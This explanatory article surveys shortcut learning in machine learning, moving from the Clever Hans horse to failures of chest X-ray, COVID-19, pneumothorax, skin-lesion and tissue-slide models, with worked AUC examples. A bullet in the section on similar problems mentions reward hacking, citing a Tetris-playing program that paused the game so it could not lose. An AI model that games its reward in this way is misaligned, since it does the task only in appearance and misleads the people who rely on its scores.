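# Shortcut learning across application domains: how spurious correlations cause failures in medical imaging, language and other AI systems

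## What is a shortcut, and how can one tell that a model uses it?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning systems to get the right answers on their developers' data by means that have little to do with the task. Researchers have described it in medical imaging, language processing, robotics, speech recognition and finance. Many of them call it the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that drew crowds in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, and answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A commission investigated the performances in 1904 and found no trickery.

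The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans* (1907), then described testing the horse when nobody present knew the answer. When Pfungst held up cards with numbers on them, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 tests if the questioner had seen the card, and in 8% of 49 if nobody had. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 10% of these 31 sums right, compared with 94% of 31 when the men knew the total. His accuracy also fell when large blinders kept him from seeing the questioner, from 89% of 56 answers to 6% of 35.

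Questioners were signalling to Hans without knowing it. They leaned forward a little to watch his hoof, which started him tapping, and jerked their heads up slightly when the count reached the right number, which stopped him. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until 20, Hans tapped 20.

Less strict tests had suggested the opposite. In 39 of 108 tests with the smaller blinders that von Osten first supplied, Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had glimpsed the questioner. Hans answered 72% of these correctly. Counting them as tests without sight, as von Osten did, would lead to the conclusion that Hans needed no visual signal.

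### Shortcuts, cues and spurious correlations

A model learns from examples, each paired with a label, which is the answer the model should give. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the data used to build and test a model but does not rest on what the task is meant to measure. The cue is the feature of the input that the shortcut uses, such as the questioner's head for Hans or the grass behind a cow for an image classifier. A cue works because of a spurious correlation, a statistical link between cue and label that holds in the development data but may not hold elsewhere.

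Published definitions differ on whether a shortcut has to fail. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that score well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) builds on that account but requires only that the model base its decisions on a feature irrelevant to the task. The broader definition suits deployed systems better because some cues are present wherever the system runs, so a rule that uses them may never visibly fail.

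Researchers similarly disagree about what "spurious" means. In *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) associate the word with links between feature and label that tend to change when real-world data shift. Steinmann and colleagues object to an earlier version of that survey, which called a feature spurious when it was "non-predictive" of the label. They point out that a feature can track the label perfectly in a dataset and still be irrelevant.

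They also distinguish two origins of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world, such as the link between waterbirds and lakes, since waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do. Others exist only in the dataset, as when a photographer signs only the waterbird pictures. Sampling that represents the world faithfully removes the second kind but not the first.

Calling a correlation a shortcut requires a judgment about what the task is, which statistics alone can't supply, and developers and users may judge differently. A statistician calls a correlation spurious when it is not causal, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that very few of the 65 machine-learning papers in their first round relied on causal theory. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it failed on new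 data, because a human would not use it, or because it did harm. One objection can apply to a correlation when another does not. For example, the moon's phase drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so brightness predicts the tide reasonably well without causing it, which is good enough for someone who only wants a forecast. Relevance also depends on the task, and for a person who wants to sort birds by habitat, the lake is the relevant feature.

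The moon in that example is a confounder, a variable that influences both the input and the label and so links them without either causing the other. (Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the cue itself, a habit that Steinmann and colleagues advise against.)

A model shows contextual bias when it relies on the surroundings of an object or person instead of the object or person itself. Geirhos and colleagues mention networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside a herd of grazing sheep. Context often helps people recognise things too. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark that controls the link between background and label, counts a context cue as harmful when it is enough to trigger the answer without the object.

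### Why ordinary training produces shortcuts

Ordinary training adjusts a model to minimize its average error on the examples, regardless of why a feature works. Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these data, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. The network learned the position rule, and it did no better than guessing on pictures where position no longer correlated with shape.

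There can be little pressure on a model to avoid a shortcut, because the shortcut may give a lower average error. In a toy example, 1,000 photographs show 500 cows and 500 camels. In 950 of them, the animal stands on its usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels. In the other 50, split evenly between the two animals, the backgrounds are swapped. A model that uses only the background classifies all of the 950 correctly and none of the 50, so its overall accuracy is 95%. A model that uses the animal's shape and is right 94% of the time on both kinds of picture classifies 47 of the 50 swapped photographs correctly, but it makes ten more errors overall.

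Testing on a random selection of held-back photographs does not expose the problem, because they have roughly the same 95-to-5 mix. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) lists this among the reasons shortcuts survive evaluation. On photographs with evenly mixed backgrounds, however, the background model drops to 50% while the shape model stays at 94%.

One remedy is to measure worst-group error rather than rely on the average. Ye and colleagues describe grouping examples by both label and cue (cow on grass, cow on sand and so on) and reporting the error in the worst group. The background model's worst-group error is 100%.

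The 50 exceptions fail to correct the rule during training, partly because a large model can memorise them and keep the rule for everything else, as Steinmann and colleagues note. Networks also tend to learn simple patterns first, and according to Geirhos and colleagues, the most common training objective for classifiers favours stopping once they have found a simple predictor. If noise makes the relevant feature harder to read than the cue, the cue is also the better predictor in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues warned in 2020 that even datasets larger by orders of magnitude still contained many opportunities for shortcuts.

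### Problems that look similar

Several other faults produce similar symptoms, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

- Data leakage gives a model information during development that will be missing in real use. A table for predicting yearly salary might contain a column for monthly salary. A shortcut needs no such slip, since its cue can be a legitimate part of the input.
- A badly chosen label makes the target itself wrong, so that even a perfect prediction does the wrong job. The nearest case in Geirhos and colleagues is an Amazon hiring tool that learned from past human decisions and preferred men. It had a shortcut too, since it inferred gender from the names of women's colleges.
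- Plain distribution shift is a change in the inputs that hurts even a model with the right features, such as blur that makes a cow's outline hard to see.
- Reward hacking is the exploitation of a loophole in the score that a system receives for its actions. One program, trained to play Tetris, paused the game so that it could not lose. Geirhos and colleagues count this as shortcut learning, but the loophole lies in the reward rather than in a correlation between cue and label.

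### Evidence that a model uses a cue

Many studies, especially medical ones, report AUC (area under the curve) instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not rise when a model always predicts the more common class. If 99% of patients are healthy, a program that gives everyone the same low score is 99% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5.

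In the toy example, camels are the positive cases, and the background model scores every photograph 1 for sand and 0 for grass. In randomly drawn pairs of one camel and one cow, the camel scores higher 90.25% of the time and ties 9.5% of the time. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is 0.9025 + 0.0475 = 0.95. Among only the photographs taken on grass, every picture scores 0, so every pair ties and the AUC is 0.5. The model has no skill at recognising camels, but one cannot tell this from the overall AUC.

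An internal test uses unseen data from the same sources as the training data, and in the toy example it would again give about 95%. The following table lists the more informative kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What the tester does | Result for the background model |
|---|---|---|
| External test | Tests on data from other sources | 50% accuracy if the new backgrounds are evenly mixed |
| Stratified test | Tests within groups in which the suspected cue is constant | AUC of 0.5 among photographs on grass |
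| Counterfactual edit | Changes the suspected cue alone and compares the answers | The answer flips when the same cow moves from grass to sand |
| Removal of the relevant input | Deletes what the task is about and keeps the rest | Still 95% with every animal cut out |
| Cue-only baseline | Trains a simple model that sees nothing but the cue | The baseline reaches 95% as well |

Pfungst's stoop until 20 was a counterfactual edit in this sense: the question stayed the same and only the cue moved.

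The five methods support different conclusions. A drop on an external test may come from distribution shift rather than a shortcut, and a good result is reassuring only if the cue no longer correlates with the label at the new source. A cue-only baseline shows that the cue is enough to reach a certain score on the dataset, but not whether a particular model got its score that way. Stratified tests and counterfactual edits provide evidence about the model itself, but someone has to suspect the right cue first.

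A model can encode a cue without using it, so finding a cue inside a model does not show that the model relies on it. Researchers test what a network encodes by training a small second classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the network's internal activity. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) applied this method to language models and found that they encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require. In artificial tasks, the models encoded such properties well above chance even when the properties were spread through the data as random noise. A probe might therefore predict an image's background from an animal classifier's internal activity with near-perfect accuracy, even if changing the background would never change the classifier's answer.

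*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, therefore treats probes as evidence that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. It is almost as cautious about heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly led to the answer. Some heatmaps highlight features the model is insensitive to, and different methods can disagree about the same image. The better test is to erase the property from the network's internal state and see whether the network's behaviour changes, an approach that *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) contrasts with probing. The erasure must alter as little else as possible, because any other alteration could also explain a changed answer.

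### Four types of failure

How a shortcut affects people depends on where the cue appears and who relies on the output. The familiar case is transfer failure, in which accuracy falls where the cue no longer goes with the label. For example, the background model's accuracy drops from 95% to 50%.

Even when a model is used in the same place as before, a shortcut can concentrate errors on a group for whom the cue is misleading, while barely lowering average accuracy. In the toy example, the swapped photographs are 5% of the total and account for every mistake. If they were patients, the model's 95% overall accuracy would not help them.

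A redundant prediction is accurate only because it relies on something the user already knows or has already done. For example, a program that detects broken arms by the plaster cast could do well in external tests at many hospitals, as long as the patients there wore casts too, but the doctor who put on the cast would learn nothing from it. Redundant predictions are the main reason not to include failure on new data in the definition of a shortcut.

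The last type, the inflated score, is a test result that overstates a model's ability because the test contains the same cue as the training data. It first harms people who choose a system by its ranking and researchers who mistake the ranking for progress. Geirhos and colleagues recommend checking surprisingly strong results against baselines that lack the intended information. One of their examples is a model that answered questions about a film without access to the film.

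## What do chest X-ray models read besides disease?

Besides the patient's heart and lungs, a chest X-ray shows the patient's position, the markers that technicians place beside the body, any tubes that doctors have already inserted, and traces of the scanner. Many of these vary with how ill the patient is or which hospital took the image, so a network can learn from them instead of from the disease.

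### The hospital as a cue

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a pneumonia detector stays accurate at hospitals that supplied none of its training data. The study used 158,323 X-rays from three US hospital systems: 112,120 from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network run by Indiana University. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

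Part of this difference came from the patients, because most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Another part came from the labels. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The network trained on both reached an AUC of 0.931 on unseen images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. On images from just one of its training hospitals, its AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

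A model can score higher on X-rays pooled from two hospitals than on those from either hospital alone because the pooled test adds pairs in which one hospital's patient has pneumonia and the other's doesn't. In most of these pairs, the model can rank the two patients correctly just by recognizing which hospital each came from.

A rule that ignores the picture and scores every Mount Sinai image 1 and every NIH image 0 would show how well the hospital alone predicts a positive label. Mount Sinai had 14,515 positives among its 42,396 images, and the NIH had 1,353 among its 112,120.

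- The true-positive rate, or the share of positive images that score 1, is 14,515 / 15,868 = 0.915.
- The false-positive rate, or the share of negative images that score 1, is 27,881 / 138,648 = 0.201.
- A random positive outscores a random negative with probability 0.915 × 0.799 = 0.731.
- The two tie, because they come from the same hospital, with probability 0.915 × 0.201 + 0.085 × 0.799 = 0.252.

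Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.731 + 0.126 = 0.857. Zech and colleagues ran a rule of this kind on their test images and got 0.861.

The same arithmetic shows roughly how well the pooled model ranked pairs from different hospitals. About 18% of the pairs lie within Mount Sinai, 7% within the NIH, and 75% across the two. Given its AUCs within each hospital, the model had to rank about 98% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly to reach an overall AUC of 0.931.

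However, a pooled score above both site scores does not prove that a model sorts images by hospital. The two networks trained at a single hospital also had pooled scores above their site scores, even though they could not have learned that Mount Sinai images are more often positive. The cross-hospital column below is calculated from the reported AUCs and the proportions in the full dataset.

| Training data | AUC within Mount Sinai | AUC within NIH | AUC on both together | Cross-hospital pairs ranked correctly | AUC in Indiana |
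|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | about 79% | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | about 89% | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | about 98% | 0.815 |

Mount Sinai's patients were older and probably sicker, which may have made the cross-hospital pairs easier for all three networks. The hospital cue plausibly explains the further rise to 98%.

The pooled model also did at least as well in Indiana as the other two, although Indiana had only 39 positive images, so chance could explain the differences there. Pooling therefore did not obviously harm the network's ability to detect pneumonia, but it inflated the internal test score. Anyone who took 0.931 as a measure of skill would expect too much of the model at a new hospital.

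Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in prevalence was responsible by building five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every dataset 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed. The second column of the table shows how well the hospital alone would predict pneumonia, calculated as above.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC of hospital alone | Model's AUC on both hospitals | Model's AUC in Indiana |
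|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally prevalent at the training hospitals, the model did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. As the hospital became more predictive of pneumonia, the internal score rose, regardless of which hospital had the higher prevalence. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital, a true confounder here, to make predictions. The evidence that this made them worse in Indiana is weaker, because the confidence intervals there for the balanced model (0.645 to 0.819) and the lowest-scoring model (0.552 to 0.730) overlap.

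Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. It used the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, but it did not need the token. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of about 36 of the 49 regions in each image individually indicated the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

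The problem can also occur when a model is trained and used at a single hospital. Another network distinguished portable scans taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common in the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so a model could also use the department as a cue for the disease. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they went through the images by hand.

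### COVID-19 detectors and their separate sources

The hospital strongly predicted the label in the pneumonia data, but in many COVID-19 datasets from 2020, an image's source determined the label completely. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) pointed out in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that developers had taken positive images from one place and negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the two sources matched the diagnosis perfectly.

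They rebuilt a dataset of this type. The 408 positive images came from an online collection of figures from scientific papers and other web sources, and the negatives came from ChestX-ray14, the public release of the same 112,120 NIH images. Networks trained on this mixture did well on unseen images from the same sources but lost about half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

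Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on images from the same dataset and poorly on the first dataset. The Spanish data had seemed like a better starting point because the positives and negatives came from one region and one research team had published both.

DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks had the same problem, so excess complexity did not explain it. The definition of a positive case also differed between the two datasets. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive without visible signs in the lungs. Images in scientific papers probably tend to show such signs. However, the drop remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19.

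Heatmaps suggested several cues, including the laterality markers, which show the patient's left or right side and differed in style between the sources. Heatmaps alone are weak evidence, so the researchers also edited the images. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the style more common among positives raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 and the other style lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, because patients in the two sources had been positioned differently.

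The positioning cue also shows why a good external test does not rule out a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found the same difference in positioning between positive and negative patients in both datasets, so a network that relied on it would keep some of its accuracy on the external test. Networks could also detect the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and either could help wherever it correlates with infection. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the performance came from signs of disease, since half of it disappeared at new hospitals and some of the rest probably came from cues that both datasets shared.

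Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to remove the more obvious cues first. They avoided pictures copied from publications, used raw files where they could and cropped each image to a box around the lungs. They also compared COVID-19 with other kinds of pneumonia, which is harder than comparing it with healthy lungs. (In many earlier studies, the comparison group consisted of children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average, so a network could have sorted them by the size of the chest.)

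| Sources of COVID-19 / pneumonia images | AUC on unseen images from the same sources | AUC on other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Hannover, Germany / NIH, US | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Valencia, Spain / Valencia, Spain | 0.96 | 0.63 |

An AUC of 0.38 means the model ranked other pneumonia patients above COVID-19 patients more often than the reverse, so whatever it had learned was misleading on data from the new sources. The perfect internal score is also suspicious, as Ben Ahmed and colleagues think it unlikely that any method could separate these two groups perfectly from the lungs alone. The model trained on Spanish data did better than chance elsewhere and may have learned something about the disease, but cropping to the lungs and matching the region were not enough to prevent shortcut learning.

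Larger hospital datasets have helped somewhat. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) retrained ten published designs on images from 25 UK hospital centres, holding out a hospital trust in Leeds for an independent test. The models did about as well as radiologists on UK patients but poorly on 852 images from a hospital in Granada, Spain. Shortcuts may not explain that drop, because the compilers of the Spanish set had selected the images by hand and cropped them.

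The models routinely failed on patients with other lung conditions and on cases that radiologists rated as mild, which is a more serious problem for clinical use. Doctors might most want a second opinion in these cases, because the signs of COVID-19 are faint or easy to confuse with something else.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Some cues are present at every hospital, so testing a model at a different hospital may not reveal that it relies on them. The best-documented example involves pneumothorax, in which air leaks between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The tube is clearly visible on an X-ray, but the edge of a collapsed lung can be subtle.

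Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019) found in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* that most of the pneumothorax images in their data contained chest drains. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) report in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* that a network trained on ChestX-ray14 had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. They also studied the same cue in a newer model.

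Patients with a drain are already being treated and are at much less risk, so the network did worst on the patients who would benefit from detection. For those with a drain, its prediction was largely redundant, since whoever inserted the drain already knew about the pneumothorax. Zech and colleagues had warned in 2018 that such a model could miss a pneumothorax in an emergency department, where patients arrive without drains.

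*Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect at a Munich hospital. The study tested a public version of CheXNet, a network trained on ChestX-ray14 to detect 14 chest conditions, on 6,258 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. Chest tubes appeared in 73% of the 1,476 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 13% of the 4,782 without a pneumothorax. The ranges in the table cover three sizes of pneumothorax.

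| Patients with pneumothorax | Patients without pneumothorax | CheXNet's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0.722–0.818 |
| With a tube | Without a tube | 0.801–0.875 |
| Without a tube | With a tube | 0.483–0.593 |

The AUC near 0.5 in the last row suggests that CheXNet did pick up signs of collapsed lungs, but that the misleading tubes roughly cancelled them out. A model that detected only tubes would get an AUC of 0 in this comparison, because it would rank every patient with a tube above every patient without one.

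The comparison in the last row is deliberately unfavourable, and few hospitals would have patients split in this way. Rudolph and colleagues therefore also ran a more realistic test on 563 upright X-rays from the emergency unit that showed no tubes. An automatic warning would be useful for patients like these. CheXNet's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.719, well below the 0.889 that its developers had reported. Three residents from specialties other than radiology did better, with a combined AUC of 0.837, and three radiology residents reached 0.964.

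*Slicing Through Bias*, a 2024 study, found that a network was consistently more confident of a pneumothorax when the image contained a chest drain. This held in two datasets, for men and women, and for patients with and without a pneumothorax.

Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, tested whether marking the disease on training images makes a model rely less on the cue. The team, from the same Munich hospital and the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers, used internal prototypes. For one prototype, about half of the positive training images had an outline of the collapsed area, and the rest had only a label. For the final prototype, every positive image had an outline.

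| Prototype | AUC, pneumothorax with tube | AUC, pneumothorax without tube | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines on 47% of positive images | 0.767 | 0.601 | 0.166 |
| Outlines on all positive images | 0.892 | 0.831 | 0.061 |

The final prototype learned from fewer images (75,067 compared with 112,120) and performed better on both groups. It also relied less on tubes, although they still affected its results, especially for small pneumothoraces. The outlines may not explain all of the improvement, since the prototype's training data came from more hospitals and 3.4% of that data came from the hospital that supplied the test images. An advantage of outlines is that nobody has to know about the cue beforehand. Developers still test new fixes on the drain example, as in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026).

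### Drains in newer models

Many recent X-ray models build on CLIP, a method that trains a network to match images with text, in this case radiologists' reports. Without further training, the model can then check for a disease by comparing how well an X-ray matches a phrase for that disease and a phrase for a normal chest. Reports contain much more information than yes-or-no labels, so these models might rely less on chest drains.

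Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six CLIP-based models. Five were better at detecting pneumothorax when the affected patients had chest drains. The improvement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a precision-based measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The abstract attributes this pattern to all six models, but the results section excludes CXR-CLIP. That exception is not very reassuring, because CXR-CLIP detected pneumothorax poorly in the main test, with an AUC of only 0.45.

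Pedersen and colleagues looked more closely at the image network of MedCLIP, one of the five, by attaching 17 small classifiers at successive depths and training each to detect pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14. The final classifier had an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. Among patients without pneumothorax, confidence in the later layers was higher for images with drains than for images without. The researchers interpret this as a sign of shortcut learning, because earlier experiments with artificial cues had found that small, localised cues show up late in a network.

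This is weaker evidence than the Munich results. The two AUCs come from a stratified test, where a drain cannot help rank patients within either group, so the 0.028 gap between them is a poor measure of reliance on drains. If the classifier sorted patients by drain, its overall AUC would probably exceed both group scores, as happened with the pooled hospitals, but it was only 0.839. The confidence measure is also ambiguous because it records how far a prediction is from 0.5 but not in which direction. Finally, the MedCLIP network stayed fixed while the classifiers learned from ChestX-ray14, so any reliance on drains could have arisen in the classifiers rather than in MedCLIP.

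The drain labels are also a problem. Human annotators had marked drains only in images with a pneumothorax, and software had labelled the rest. Pedersen and colleagues checked five images and found a drain in three that the software had labelled as having none. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but wrong labels would put images in the wrong groups of a stratified test and make any difference between the groups harder to detect.

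### Masked and edited X-rays

Masking only requires knowing where the disease should be, whereas the tests so far required someone to suspect a particular cue. If a model can still detect lung disease after the lungs are masked out of the X-ray, it must be using something else.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, applied this test to five conditions in 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish dataset. They blacked out either the exact shape of the lungs or a rectangle around them, which also hides their outline and much of the surrounding area. Networks trained and tested on images with the rectangle blacked out still had AUCs of at least 0.74 for every condition. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.77, so these facts might explain some of the result but probably not all of it.

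Networks trained on complete images did better when the researchers removed the lungs than when they removed everything else. With only the lungs left, some scores were close to chance. This does not show that the lungs were useless to the networks, because isolated lungs on a black background look unlike anything in the training data. Some signs of disease also lie outside them, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs.

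To test whether a person could use the remaining evidence, the researchers showed masked images to a radiology resident with five years of experience. In the images without lungs, the resident found 2 of 35 conditions, one of them an enlarged heart. This makes it less likely that the networks relied on ordinary medical signs, although a network may detect real signs that people overlook. On ChestX-ray14, the networks trained without the lung rectangle dropped to AUCs between 0.52 and 0.58, as expected if their cues were specific to the Spanish data. But networks trained on complete images also did poorly there, with AUCs between 0.56 and 0.72.

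Masking can also miss a shortcut that lies inside the relevant region. The same researchers tested networks that detect glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye, where the relevant region is the optic disc. Without the disc, performance was close to chance, as it should be. But when the researchers took a network given only the disc and enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images alone, its AUC rose to 1.0. The network was apparently using the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma.

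Editing an image can reveal such cases because it changes one feature and leaves the region in place. *RoentMod* (2025) introduced a tool that alters real X-rays according to a text prompt, for example by adding a particular disease. Tests with these images showed that several models used the presence of any disease as a shortcut, so a model asked about one condition may partly be responding to a different one. Ordinary tests could easily miss this, since sick patients often have several conditions at once.

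In the edited X-rays, some diseases appeared together more often than they should have, and an enlarged heart often showed up regardless of the prompt. The tool may also make small changes that people cannot see, in which case a changed answer would not prove that the intended edit caused it. Training on a mix of real and edited X-rays removed the shortcut and improved results on new data. However, the retrained model showed a slight shortcut in the opposite direction because each generated image contained only one disease.

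## What do models for skin, tissue and surgical images learn from equipment and workflow?

Like chest X-rays, other medical images contain traces of earlier care, such as a drain, and of the machine that took the picture. Dermatologists photograph suspicious moles next to a ruler, laboratories differ in how they stain and scan tissue, and surgeons point the light where they intend to cut.

### Rulers, ink and plasters in skin photographs

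Skin cancer models classify close-up photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Many developers train them on ISIC, a public image collection. *Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) lists several known spurious cues in the 2019 edition of ISIC. Colourful plasters tend to appear near benign lesions, and rulers and skin-marker ink near malignant ones.

A model that treats a plaster as a sign of a harmless lesion could miss a melanoma, and one that treats ink as a sign of cancer could flag a harmless mole. If dermatologists mostly mark the lesions that already worry them, a model that reacts to the ink adds nothing to their judgment, even when its prediction is correct.

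Pahde and colleagues trained a standard image network on the ISIC photographs and calculated how much each internal unit contributed to a melanoma prediction. When they grouped the melanoma images by these contributions, one of the unusual clusters consisted of pictures with rulers. They also grouped the units and found sets that responded to rulers, to hair and to a bluish tint. This is better evidence than a probe would give because it accounts for how each unit affects the prediction, but it doesn't show how many diagnoses would change if the rulers were removed.

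Comparing ordinary heatmaps revealed a black circular border, like the edge of a microscope's view, that the researchers had added to some melanoma images as a check, but it did not reveal the ruler. The border is always in the same place, so its heatmaps look alike, whereas a ruler can lie anywhere in the picture. Searching for unusual clusters can also fail. In a parallel experiment on images of the digestive tract, the researchers stamped a fake time on pictures of diseased patients, and this cue dominated the model's behaviour so much that it did not clearly stand out as unusual.

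Editing the photographs tests more directly whether a model relies on the equipment in them. *Uncovering and correcting shortcut learning in machine learning models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) used images in which colour calibration charts appeared only next to benign lesions. Nauta and colleagues inserted charts into malignant images and painted them out of benign ones, which confirmed that trained models relied on the charts, according to the summary in *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Protserov, Repalo and colleagues, 2026).

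A lesion's position in the image can also be a cue, because photographers usually put the lesion in the middle of the frame. Protserov and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Lin, Weng and colleagues in which models that outline lesions did worse when the lesion was off-centre. Randomly cropping the training images helped.

### Gene mutations predicted from tissue slides

Researchers can crop out a ruler or paint over it, but in tissue slides the cue can be part of the tumour, which makes it much harder to remove.

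Pathologists diagnose cancer by looking at thin slices of tissue stained with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin. To choose a drug, doctors often also need to know the tumour's biomarkers, which are measurable properties such as a particular gene mutation. Measuring these usually takes another laboratory test, so developers have trained models to predict biomarkers from the stained slide alone, which would be faster and cheaper.

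*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models detect the biomarker they are meant to detect, using data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. Biomarkers in the training data depended strongly on one another and on features such as tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks. A model can therefore predict one biomarker by recognising another.

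The clearest example involves two biomarkers of colorectal cancer, a mutation in the BRAF gene and microsatellite instability (MSI). In MSI, short repeated stretches of DNA change length because the cell no longer repairs copying errors properly. Tumours with MSI often have a BRAF mutation, which is less common in tumours without MSI. A model that had learned what MSI looks like under the microscope could therefore predict BRAF mutations fairly well without learning anything about BRAF.

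As an invented example of how large this effect could be, suppose that 150 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and that BRAF mutations occur in 40% of those and 6% of the rest.

| | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation |
|---|---|---|
| MSI | 60 | 90 |
| No MSI | 51 | 799 |

A model that gives every tumour with MSI a score of 1 and every other tumour a score of 0 would flag 60 of the 111 tumours with a BRAF mutation (a true-positive rate of 0.54) and 90 of the 889 without one (a false-positive rate of 0.10). Its AUC for BRAF is 0.72. Among the 150 tumours with MSI, however, every tumour scores 1, so the AUC is 0.5. A model that detected the mutation itself would keep its AUC within this group.

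Dawood and colleagues ran this stratified test on real models. The AUC for MSI dropped substantially when they held BRAF status constant, and BRAF showed a similar pattern when they held MSI constant. Their replies to reviewers, in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, explain why this matters for patients. MSI predicts that a tumour will respond to drugs that release the immune system's brakes, while doctors treat BRAF-mutated tumours with drugs that block BRAF and related proteins. If a model confuses the two biomarkers, a patient whose tumour has only one of them could get the wrong treatment, even though the model's overall AUC is high.

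### How much of the score is just tumour grade?

Grade is the other main cue in the study. The replies in the Nature Biomedical Engineering file give AUCs for predicting mutations in TP53, a gene that is often mutated in cancer, from slides of endometrial tumours. The researchers trained two models on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection, one to predict TP53 mutations alone and the other to predict several biomarkers at once. They tested both on a second collection, CPTAC.

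| Model | Test data | AUC, all tumours | AUC, high-grade tumours only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP53 alone | TCGA | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Several biomarkers | TCGA | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| TP53 alone | CPTAC | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Several biomarkers | CPTAC | 0.74 | 0.60 |

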